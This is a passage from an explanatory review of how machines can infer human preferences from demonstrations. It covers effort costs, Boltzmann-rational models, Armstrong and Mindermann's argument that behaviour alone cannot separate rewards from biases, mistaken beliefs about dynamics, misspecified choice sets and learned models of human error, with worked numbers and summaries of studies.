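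Adults make similar judgments when asked for numerical estimates. In *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions*, they saw an agent's path across two kinds of terrain, with packages it could collect on the way, and estimated how hard each terrain was to cross and how much the agent wanted each package. A model that inferred costs and rewards together matched their inferences better than simpler models that inferred only the goal.

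The evidence from infants is more mixed. In *What's worth the effort*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues showed 24 ten-month-olds an animated circle that could jump over walls to reach two other shapes. The circle jumped a low wall but refused a medium one for the first shape, and jumped a medium wall but refused a high one for the second. When the walls were gone, the infants looked at the screen for 28 seconds on average if the circle went to the shape it had made less effort for, and 22 seconds if it went to the other. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the circle to choose the shape it had worked harder to reach. With ramps of different steepness instead of walls, the difference was smaller (31 against 27 seconds) and appeared only in infants who saw the surprising choice first.

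Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, tested 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months. An agent set off toward two identical balls, one near and one far, and the video froze before it was clear which it would choose. Of the time infants spent looking at the two balls, 61 percent went to the nearer one, reliably more than half. When the researchers removed the balls and left only the doors that had been in front of them, the figure was 54 percent, but a direct comparison found no evidence of a difference between the two situations. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found no sign of this expectation in ten-month-olds. However, the 14-month-olds in *Better Together* looked longer when an agent chose the costlier of two ways to reach the same goal.

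Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that their theory describes how people *explain* behavior and may not describe how they behave. A machine could still use the formula as long as demonstrators do weigh quality against effort.

### Three runs

To put effort into the Boltzmann-rational model, a learner subtracts an effort cost c from the task reward:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β · (r_task(ξ) − c(ξ)))

Suppose a person can guide the robot arm in three ways and β is 1. One of the three, a careful run, does the job best but takes the most effort.

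| Run | Task reward | Effort cost | Reward minus effort | Share of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 6 | 4 | 11.7% |
| Shortcut | 7 | 1 | 6 | 86.7% |
| Sloppy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.6% |

Each run's share is its exponential divided by the sum of all three. For the shortcut, that is e⁶ / (e⁴ + e⁶ + e²), or about 403 / 465. The average demonstration earns a task reward of 7.3, so the performance–judgment gap is 2.7 points.

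Now the same person watches recordings of the careful run and the shortcut, and picks the better one. The person doesn't produce either run, so effort drops out of the formula and only the task rewards count. The careful run wins with probability e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁷), or about 95 percent. So the person almost always prefers the careful run despite almost always demonstrating the shortcut, without changing their mind or making a mistake.

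A learner that ignores effort will treat the demonstrations as a direct guide to task reward. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the difference in value between two runs is the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often people choose them. The shortcut appears 7.4 times as often as the careful run, and the logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so the learner values the shortcut 2 points above the careful run. More data reduces the margin of error from about 0.3 points after 100 demonstrations to about 0.03 after 10,000, but the estimate still centers on the wrong answer.

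A learner that knows how much effort each run takes can correct its estimate of the task reward. The careful run appears to be 2 points worse than the shortcut, but it takes 5 more points of effort. Adding those 5 points back gives the careful run its true lead of 3 points in task reward.

The correction works only if the learner also assumes the right β. If the person's β were 2, the shortcut would be even more common in the demonstrations, and a learner that assumed β = 1 would conclude that the shortcut was 4 points ahead. Adding 5 points back to the careful run would put it ahead by only 1. If the person's β were 3, the shortcut's apparent lead would be 6, and it would still rank first after the correction.

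### Why demonstrations alone cannot reveal the split

The learner needs to know the effort costs to make this correction, and the demonstrations do not contain them. The formula uses only reward minus cost, so any reward and cost with the same difference lead to the same behavior. All three people in this table would demonstrate the three runs in the same proportions.

| | Task reward (careful, shortcut, sloppy) | Effort cost (careful, shortcut, sloppy) | Run they would judge best |
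|---|---|---|---|
| Values care but finds it tiring | 10, 7, 2 | 6, 1, 0 | Careful |
| Doesn't mind effort and likes the shortcut | 4, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | Shortcut |
| Enjoys moving carefully but thinks it does the job badly | 1, 6, 2 | −3, 0, 0 | Shortcut |

The negative cost in the last row makes sense because, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out, an action can be rewarding in itself, and the outcome can be the costly part. They suggest that people settle on one explanation by first assuming that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and looking for another explanation only when this one fails.

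A machine can start with expectations too, but those expectations then largely determine its answer. Suppose a learner begins with no idea whether the careful run is better than the shortcut, and guesses that it takes about 5 points more effort. If it is nearly certain of that guess, the demonstrations lead it to conclude that the careful run is 3 points better. If it is as unsure about the effort as about the reward, its estimate falls halfway between no difference and 3 points, at 1.5. (This assumes that its uncertainty about each follows a bell curve.) More demonstrations of the same task would not move the estimate from 1.5 toward 3.

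The learner needs to know which of the three explanations is right when a robot will act for the person, because the robot doesn't get tired in the same way. All three lead to the same prediction of what the person will demonstrate next, so someone has to supply information that the demonstrations lack.

### Changing the effort or the task

One option is to make the task easier and see how the demonstrations change. Suppose a motor supports the robot arm and halves the effort of every run. The careful run is now worth 10 − 3 = 7 to the demonstrator and the shortcut 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, so the careful run becomes the most common demonstration, at 62 percent. From the demonstrations alone, a learner can see that the careful run has gone from 2 points behind the shortcut to 0.5 points ahead. Halving the effort therefore improved its position by 2.5 points, and removing the other half would add 2.5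 more, which gives the true lead of 3.

For this calculation, the learner has to know that the motor halved the effort and didn't change how well each run does the job. The demonstrator also has to notice that the arm has become lighter, since people act on what they believe about the system even when they are wrong.

Another option is to change the reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a person's reward into an unknown part that stays the same in every task and a known part that depends on the task. For a driver, the unknown part might be courtesy toward pedestrians and other drivers, and the known part a reward for parking in a particular space. One task cannot reveal the unknown part, since infinitely many reward functions would lead to the same behavior. But a learner that can choose the tasks can find it by a binary search:

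1. The learner sets up a task in which the person can either stay in some situation or leave for a neutral one that is worth zero.
2. It adds a known bonus or penalty for staying.
3. If the person stays, the unknown value plus the bonus must be at least zero. If the person leaves, it must be zero or less. Either answer rules out half of the remaining range, and the learner adjusts the bonus for the next task.

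If the unknown value lies between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find it to within 0.01. More situations don't require more tasks, because the learner can run all the searches at once. This assumes that each demonstration shows what the person would do in every situation, but real demonstrators rarely show that much.

Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a behavior for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the proposal is noticeably worse than the best one. The learner keeps track of the region in which the unknown values could lie and acts as if the truth were at its center. Each mistake lets it cut away about half of the region. They proved an upper limit on the number of mistakes, but it is loose. For ten unknown values and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula allows more than 1,000 mistakes. If the same task keeps coming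 back, the learner may never find the unknown values, but it won't need to, because it can copy the first demonstration.

Amin and colleagues' method doesn't by itself separate a dislike of effort from other wishes. It assumes that people behave optimally for the sum of a known reward and an unknown one, so a constant dislike of effort ends up in the unknown reward along with courtesy. The learner might discover that a driver avoids a narrow street, but not whether the driver wants to spare the residents or dislikes the tight steering. The learner can tell these apart only if the effort changes while the person's wishes stay the same, as when a motor supports the person's arm.

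### Measuring the effort, or asking for judgments

A learner can also use an independent measure of effort, such as Morel and colleagues' measurements of how hard arm movements feel. But these measurements use their own units, such as repetitions of a standard movement, and don't show how much task reward a person would give up to avoid one unit.

A learner can use human judgments to work out how much each unit of effort lowers a run's apparent reward in demonstrations. Suppose measurements show that the careful run takes 6 units of effort, the shortcut 1 and the sloppy run none. If people prefer the careful run to the shortcut in 95 percent of comparisons, its task reward must be 3 points higher. In the demonstrations, it seems 2 points lower. The 5 extra units of effort therefore account for a 5-point difference, or one point each. The shortcut seems 4 points better than the sloppy run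 in the demonstrations, so adding back one point for its effort makes its task reward 5 points higher, even though nobody has compared those two.

Comparisons are useful because judging takes the same work whichever run the person picks. That work may make people careless, but unlike the effort of producing a run, it doesn't favor one answer over the other.

But comparisons have a scale problem too. If a person is twice as consistent when judging as when demonstrating, a learner that uses the same β for both will estimate that the careful run is 6 points better than the shortcut, and will therefore overestimate the penalty for effort. It will still put the two runs in the right order. If a robot only has to choose among runs that people have compared, the order is enough, and the robot can rank them without the demonstrations. The size of the difference matters when the robot has to weigh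 quality against something else, such as the risk of breaking the cup.

People may also let effort affect their judgments. A judge who imagines having to guide the arm might forgive the shortcut, so asking "which result would you rather have?" is probably safer than asking "which run would you have done?"

### Inferring effort from the movement itself

A recorded movement contains more information than a choice among three runs. It shows how fast the hand accelerated, when it slowed down and how it corrected errors. *Inverse optimal control* uses these details to estimate the costs that a person or animal was trading off, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward.

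*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) starts from a well-tested model of movement. A person tries to bring the hand to a target, with an effort penalty at every moment that grows with the square of the motor command. Stronger commands are also noisier, so forceful movements are less accurate as well as more tiring. The person sees the hand only imperfectly and acts on an estimate of where it is.

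A researcher has a harder job than the person, because they can record the movement but not the commands or the person's estimate of the hand's position. The method handles this in three steps:

1. Assume some values for the cost of effort and for the costs of still moving or accelerating at the end, and calculate the best way to control the hand under those costs.
2. Go through the recorded movement moment by moment, keeping a probability distribution over what the person believed, and calculate how likely the next recorded position was.
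3. Adjust the costs until the recorded movements are as likely as possible.

On simulated reaching movements, where the true costs were known, the estimates were close, with an average error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. When the researchers left out the extra noise that comes with strong commands, the error rose to 1.77, and even with the average amount of noise filled in, it was 0.70. This is probably because people move gently both to save effort and to stay accurate, so a method that ignores the effect on accuracy attributes all of the gentleness to the other costs.

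The method also worked on simulated eye movements and on 2,000 randomly generated control problems. The only real data came from an earlier experiment in which a rhesus monkey reached for targets to earn a reward. Simulations with the inferred costs closely resembled the monkey's movements, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the estimates were right. The method has not yet been shown to recover a human demonstrator's effort costs.

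The method avoids the problem of many possible splits partly because effort and task reward affect movement differently. In the model, effort costs build up throughout the movement, while the target matters at the end. But the method relies on strong assumptions. The researchers took the arm's mechanics and the amount of noise as given and fixed the mathematical form of effort in advance. If demonstrators also dislike something else, such as boredom, the method will attribute it to one of the costs in the model.

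*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more realistic mechanics, such as an arm with two joints, and also estimated how noisy the person's movements and perception were. On simulated reaches, half of its estimates were within 11 percent of the true value. An earlier type of method, which doesn't model what the person can see, had half of its estimates within 93 percent. On a simulated navigation task, the figures were 31 and 199 percent.

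Straub and colleagues also show that a learner can mistake information gathering, as well as effort, for a preference. In one simulation, an agent had to reach a target in a room where it could locate itself accurately only near a light. It walked to the light first and then to the target. The earlier type of method inferred that the agent liked being in that part of the room. Straub and colleagues' method correctly inferred that the agent went there only to find out where it was. A robot that learned the mistaken preference would stand by the light even if it had perfect sensors.

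Schultheis and colleagues suggest training humanoid robots with inferred costs, including those inferred from teachers who perform imperfectly. The robot could keep the parts of the cost that describe the task, such as stopping on the target, and replace the person's effort cost with its own energy use. Straub and colleagues warn that when a model has many unknown parameters, several explanations could again fit equally well.

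### Can behavior ever be enough?

All of these methods assume something about how people get from what they want to what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a learner cannot avoid such assumptions, however much behavior it observes.

One way to model a person is as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases and limitations. A learner has to infer both, but *every* reward function can be paired with a planner that would produce the behavior the learner observes. For example, when a person carries a cup of coffee across a table, their behavior is consistent with trying to spill it, provided the learner assumes they are very bad at spilling.

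Varying the tasks doesn't solve this problem, though it helps a lot when people behave optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more tasks would reveal nothing new. Even then, for any policy the learner adopts, some reward function fits the behavior and makes the policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

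Scientists usually deal with many possible explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behavior regardless of the reward.
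- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

In any explanation that fits, running the planner on the reward reproduces the behavior, so the explanation cannot be much shorter than a description of the behavior itself. Each of the three absurd explanations is only such a description plus a few short instructions, which makes it about as short as an explanation can be.

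A sensible explanation is probably longer because it also has to specify which parts of the behavior are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A sensible explanation would have to specify how large the effect is for each person and product. People disagree about what is irrational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Their judgments about what is irrational are extra information that the behavior doesn't contain.

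Even if a learner found the right explanation, simplicity would not distinguish it from a reversed version in which the person wants the exact opposite and the planner aims for the lowest reward instead of the highest, because reversing both adds almost nothing to the length of the program that describes the explanation.

To conclude that the person with the three runs "wants care but finds it tiring", the learner would have to rule out the other rows of the table, and also the possibility that the person wants the worst possible result and is bad at getting it. Two explanations of a person's behavior can make the same predictions but lead a robot to do opposite things. This is different from science, where, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a commentary on the paper, points out, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful.

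### Replies to the argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and claim only that the result holds for reasonable languages, in which operations such as "pick the option with the highest reward" are short. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but a language that made the correct explanation short would need the answer built into it.

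Critics have also proposed other measures of simplicity. Programs that take a long time to run could count as more complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd explanations can run about as fast as the behavior itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd explanations but still allow mixtures that use one in some situations and another in the rest. It would also allow the mirror image, whose two parts are about as complex as the originals.

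The claim that sensible explanations are complex is a weaker part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, based on examples and on the failure of philosophers, economists and programmers to find a simple recipe. If it is wrong, a sensible explanation might be about as simple as the absurd ones. Simplicity still couldn't be used to choose between them, and it wouldn't help with the mirror image.

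Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone, since people regularly work out what others want and often agree about it. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable wish or choice. The naïve utility calculus seems to be one, since people assume by default that actions have costs, that outcomes have value and that others try to gain more than they give up. Sharing such assumptions allows people to be right about each other, but a machine has to get them from something other than observation alone.

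The practical remedies also rely on normative assumptions. Amin and colleagues' method assumes that the person wants the bonus, which rules out someone who always picks the worst option. Learning from comparisons requires assuming that people tend to choose the run they consider better, which means assuming β is positive. Without that assumption, a comparison is just more behavior to explain. Nearly everyone would accept these mild assumptions for the coffee cup. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to them, and write that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient.

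Examining what happens inside the person might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She might call because she wants to win money and has calculated that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could see whether it calculated the odds or studied Bob's behavior, as long as the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean. Measuring how hard a demonstrator's muscles work is a more limited way to look inside the person.

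### When effort should still count

Once a learner has separated effort from task reward, it still has to decide whether to ignore the effort. A robot that carries coffee doesn't need to spare the demonstrator's arms, because the demonstrator is no longer carrying anything. But some of what a demonstrator avoids will still be worth avoiding when the robot does the task.

Time is the most common example. Suppose the careful run's 6 points of effort are 2 for tired muscles and 4 for waiting, and the shortcut involves no noticeable wait. A robot spares people only the tired muscles. The person waiting for the coffee gets 10 − 4 = 6 points from the careful run and 7 from the shortcut, so a learner that added back all of the effort would choose the wrong run. Judgments reflect this only if the judges experience the wait, so sped-up recordings will make slow robots look better than they are.

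A person's preferences also include effort when they will keep doing part of the work. A robot that hands someone a tool should account for how far they like to reach. An app that plans a walking route should not treat a detour around a steep hill as laziness to correct, because the user would have to climb the hill.

Some people want the effort itself. Someone who regularly walks two miles to a café may love the walk as well as the coffee. A learner that assumes they want only the coffee might send a robot to deliver it, which would remove the part of the trip they like more. Changing the effort can help separate the two, because someone who walks only for the coffee will accept a lift, while someone who likes the walk will often refuse. The learner could also ask them, which would be quicker.

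## What can be learned when the demonstrator lacks control or misunderstands the system?

A person who tries hard can still give a poor demonstration because they misunderstand how the machine works. Suppose someone driving a cart at 4 meters per second wants to stop at a line on the floor. The brakes slow the cart by 1 meter per second every second, so it needs 8 meters to stop. (The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate.) The driver thinks the brakes are twice as strong, so they brake 4 meters before the line and stop 4 meters past it.

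A standard learner uses an accurate model of the cart and treats the driver as if they understood the cart too. A driver who understood the cart and braked at that point would be aiming to stop 4 meters past the line, so the learner infers that this was the driver's goal.

A learner that knew what the driver believed would interpret the same action correctly. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) based a method on this idea in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* They call a person's beliefs about what each action will cause an *internal dynamics model*, and assume that an action that is wrong in the real world may be nearly right under that model. They cite a classic study in which people, much like the cart driver, predicted the paths of moving objects as if inertia were weak or absent.

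Some of the most direct evidence that such beliefs cause errors comes from monkeys. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) trained two rhesus monkeys to move a computer cursor with their brain signals. The researchers had chosen the rule that turned brain signals into movement, so they knew exactly what each command did, and they estimated from the neural activity what the monkey expected it to do. The monkeys hit nearly every target, on average in less than a second. But a mismatch between the expected and actual effects of their commands explained roughly 65 percent of their movement errors, so random noise can account for only about a third.

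### Working out beliefs from known goals

Reddy and colleagues call their method *inverse soft Q-learning*. A Q-value is the total reward a person expects if they take a particular action now and continue sensibly afterwards. The method works out what a person believes from tasks whose goals are known, then uses those beliefs to interpret tasks whose goals are not:

1. The person performs several tasks with known goals, such as flying to a marked landing site. The learner records each situation s and the action a that the person took in it.
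2. The learner starts with a guess at the person's beliefs, in the form of a function T that gives the probability of each next situation s′ after each action. Under those beliefs, the value of an action is Q(s, a) = the average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]. R is the known reward, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. V(s′) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s′, a′)) over all actions a′, a smoothed version of the best Q-value available in s′.
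3. The learner predicts that the person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). This is the Boltzmann rule applied to single actions.
4. The learner adjusts T and the Q-values together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, with a penalty whenever the Q-values do not follow from the beliefs.
5. On a new task, the learner keeps T and looks for the goal that would make the person's actions sensible under it.

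In the cart example, the learner first watches the driver try to stop at a line whose position the learner knows. The driver brakes 4 meters before the line, which makes sense only if they expect the brakes to be twice as strong as they are. When the driver later brakes at the 30-meter mark, the learner infers that they want to stop at 34 meters, although the cart will stop at 38. A robot that took over could brake at 26 meters and stop where the driver intended.

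The learner can work out the cart's real physics by comparing each action with its outcome, but that isn't enough to find the driver's beliefs, because the recording doesn't show what the driver expected to happen.

Reddy and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the real physics and that the person's beliefs don't change. The second assumption suits someone who has practiced some and still finds the system awkward, but not a beginner who is improving quickly.

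### Why one task is not enough

If the learner sees only one task, it can explain any action by assuming that the person expected it to lead straight to the target. A second task with a target somewhere else rules out some of these false explanations, because the same button pressed in the same place cannot lead straight to both targets. Each additional task rules out more.

The tasks also need to differ in a way that distinguishes a wrong belief from a late reaction. At 4 meters per second, a driver who understands the brakes but reacts a second late will stop 4 meters past the line, just like the driver with the wrong belief. At 8 meters per second, the driver with the wrong belief overshoots by 16 meters and the one who reacts late by 8.

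Reddy and colleagues' other remedy is to assume that the person's beliefs are not too far from reality. Under this assumption, which they call an *action intent prior*, the person expects each button to do something that some real action could do. A user may think that the left button moves them up, because another button really does, but not that it teleports them to the target. The learner then only has to work out which real action the person meant by each press. The assumption would presumably fit poorly for someone who believes in something impossible, such as a heavy cart that stops instantly.

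### Simulated users and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. Some of these users had to reach one of 49 targets on a 7-by-7 grid while misunderstanding which key did what. The method estimated their beliefs more accurately as the number of training tasks grew. The action intent prior helped when a user mixed up the keys in the same way on every square, but its effect varied when the mix-up changed from square to square.

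Another simulated user had to move a point to a target with arrow keys. The keys changed the point's speed a little at a time, but the user believed that they set the speed directly and that the point would stop when no key was pressed. As a result, the point swung back and forth around the target or flew off the edge. The method correctly recovered both beliefs, and software that used them to correct the user's key presses brought the point almost directly to the target.

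Knowing users' beliefs also helped a learner infer unknown rewards. On the grid, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method failed to learn the right reward from users with mixed-up keys, but succeeded when given the estimated beliefs. A method that tried to learn rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the method given the estimated beliefs. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behavior alone cannot separate what people want from how they go wrong. Tasks with known goals supply the missing information.

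To test real people, Reddy and colleagues had 12 participants play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. After some practice, each person played 45 rounds with help from the software and 45 without. The nine landing sites served as tasks with known goals. The learner searched 100 random versions of the game's physics for those in which the players' unassisted actions made the most sense. The best fit was a game that ran more slowly than the real one. Players did seem to act as if gravity were weaker than it was, which made them crash often.

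The software worked out where the player expected each key press to take the lander, then took whichever real action came closest to that result. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also switched actions 84 times a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the lander steady.

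The help also slowed the lander by 30 percent on average, which would probably make the game easier for anyone, and the study had no condition that only slowed the lander. The result does not prove that players had false beliefs. Someone who knows how fast the game runs but cannot keep up may play as if it were slower. Reddy and colleagues similarly mention that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to think through.

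### When the best behavior was out of reach

A person can understand a system perfectly and still be unable to make it do what they want, like the joystick user who could not keep the coffee cup level. A learner that correctly infers such a person's beliefs can still be wrong about what the person is able to do.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Its opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger bag next to it. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

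In simulations on four grids with patches of lava, Freedman and colleagues gave the person and the robot different choice sets and measured the robot's *regret*, which is how much less reward it earned than a robot that knew the person's real options. Regret is negative when the robot's wrong assumption about those options happened to help.

| Robot's assumed options, compared with the person's real ones | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
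|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.06 |

The errors were usually harmless, since the median regret was zero in every row, but the last row includes a case with a regret of 24.7. This happens when the person's choice is the worst of all the options the robot considers. For example, a person who has only two routes, both bad, picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot compares that route only with shorter ones that have less lava, it infers that the person likes lava and long walks.

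When the person can choose the best option, the robot's errors about which options the person had can cancel out. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if the person would pick the same option from the actual choice set and the one the robot assumes, and if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. They suggest that robots lean toward assuming a large choice set, because this makes the harmless cases more likely and the worst one less likely.

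Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite. They proved that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates what a person can do becomes certain of the wrong reward, while a robot that underestimates it learns nothing. This second outcome occurs when the robot thinks the demonstration was the person's only option, because every reward then explains it equally well. Their proofs assume that the person always picks the best option they have and that the robot knows this.

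Which advice is better seems to depend on whether the best behavior was available to the person. In Freedman and colleagues' figures, adding extra options helped slightly when it was available and hurt when it wasn't, and it usually isn't available to someone struggling with a joystick. Their figures give less support to the idea that a small set makes a robot cautious, since robots that left out real options tended to be too confident.

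A robot can't learn a person's limits by waiting for them to show everything they can do, because people avoid their worst options when they are teaching. Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of a user who can either tilt a cup or turn it over completely. If β is 5, there is at most a 29 percent chance that the user will turn the cup over even once in 50 demonstrations.

Their robot instead generates alternatives from the demonstrations. It adds small random errors, finds similar motions that need fewer joystick commands, and finds others in which the commands change less often. It assumes the person could have made any of these motions. If a user spills some coffee, most of the alternatives spill more, so the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright. The robot can then keep it upright better than the user did.

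Ten students tested the method on three tasks that the researchers had made too hard to demonstrate properly. In the coffee task, the cup tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. The robot estimated the reward more accurately than one that assumed people could do anything and one that considered only random errors. The students also rated its behavior significantly higher. But the method assumes that people fall short of what they want. If a skilled user deliberately keeps exactly 20 centimeters from a wall, and the alternatives all pass closer, the robot may learn that farther is always better.

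### Planning with a simplified picture

People also leave things out when they plan. Psychologists call this simplified mental version of a task a *construal*. Someone planning to overtake on a highway will think about the car ahead and the one in the passing lane, and ignore a car parked on the roadside. This saves effort and usually does no harm.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give an example where the missing detail matters. Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

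Their remedy, *inverse construal*, is to infer the reward R and the person's simplified picture T̃ together:

P(R, T̃ | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

This works only if the learner sees the person in situations where the missing detail matters and in others where it doesn't. Suppose Alice visits three neighborhoods, and in two of them she can reach the bakery only by a shortcut. She goes to the restaurant in those two and to the bakery in the third.

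| What Alice prefers | Does she know about the shortcuts? | Where she would go |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | Bakery, bakery, bakery |
| Bakery | No | Bakery, restaurant, restaurant |
| Restaurant | Yes or no | Restaurant, restaurant, restaurant |

Only the second row fits. A learner that assumes everyone knows about the shortcuts lacks that row, so it settles on the restaurant, which she visited more often. When Rane and colleagues simulated this problem, the standard learner was confident in the wrong answer, while the learner that considered both possibilities was right.

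They also showed the same paths to 100 people. When the traveler knew about the shortcuts or preferred the goal that was always reachable, 98 or 99 percent of participants identified the preference correctly. In Alice's case, which was harder, 70 percent did, still much better than guessing. The instructions had told participants that some travelers might not notice the shortcuts, and people without that hint might do worse.

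Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring construals. The limit is proportional to γ / (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on later rewards, and to the difference between the real task and the person's picture of it. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the first factor from 90 to 9,900. Typical losses may be much smaller than this worst case, but small misunderstandings can matter a lot in long tasks.

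When a demonstrator overlooks a detail, a learner cannot always explain the resulting behavior with an unusual reward. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who tended to ignore ice, on which the car slipped sideways 40 percent of the time. They allowed a standard learner to explain the driving with a bonus for driving on ice, random errors and a different weight on later rewards. The simulated driver had driven over two ice patches about equally often. The learner's best imitation drove mostly over the first, was more erratic, and sometimes didn't reach the goal.

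Banerjee and colleagues' method estimates how strongly a driver tends to notice or ignore each type of object. It recovered these tendencies well for ice and traffic cones, but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a heavy penalty that drivers paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving revealed little about those habits. In a more realistic simulator based on recorded traffic scenes, the method needed about 12 minutes of driving from each driver. It estimated habits only for simulated drivers, and it assumes that what the drivers want is already known.

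### Asking about what the person neglected

A learner that suspects a gap in the demonstrations can also ask about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone who carries a cup past a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright.

Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task a weight θᵢ, for how much the person cares about it, and a rationality coefficient βᵢ, for how consistently the person attends to it. In their formula for the probability of a demonstration, the two appear only as the product βᵢθᵢ. If a person pays no attention to the laptop, the product is zero however much they care about it, so the demonstrations cannot reveal θᵢ.

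Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares the variation with simulations in which the feature did or didn't matter, and uses a language model to judge which features people are likely to care about. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. It relies on these new demonstrations for the neglected features. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered people's rewards significantly better than asking random questions or collecting more demonstrations without guidance.

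The method will probably miss consistent mistakes. If someone misjudges the arm's width and always passes too close to the laptop, their demonstrations will vary little, and the robot will treat the distance as deliberate.

### Assuming a model of human error or learning one

Most of these methods assume that people make a particular kind of mistake, such as acting on false beliefs or having limited attention. If the assumption is right, mistakes can even be useful. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a simulated person choosing whether to risk falling into a hole on the way to one of two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk to reach the larger reward, so a learner that knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

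A learner that makes the wrong assumption about why a demonstrator errs can reach absurd conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so they can do it again.

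Shah and colleagues tried to learn the error from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator turns rewards into actions. In one version, they trained it on 7,000 simulated grids with known rewards and the demonstrator's action in every square. They then used the network to infer the rewards on 1,000 new grids from the demonstrator's actions. The method requires demonstrators to plan the same way on every grid.

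A second version, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. It earned about 86 percent of the possible reward on average, compared with 90 percent for the version with known rewards. Without that starting point, it earned about 3 percent, probably because nothing then favored sensible explanations over reversed ones.

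On average, both versions did better than the same type of network trained to assume that demonstrators were perfect (67 percent) or Boltzmann-rational (80 percent). But the network was itself an imprecise planner. Shah and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed every demonstrator was perfect and calculated exactly what such a demonstrator would do.

| Simulated demonstrator | Exact planning, assumes a perfect demonstrator | Learned from known rewards |
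|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98.1% | 86.9% |
| Overrates the chance that a move will work | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| Looks only a few steps ahead | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| Makes random errors | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| Makes random errors and overrates its chances | 8.7% | 79.2% |

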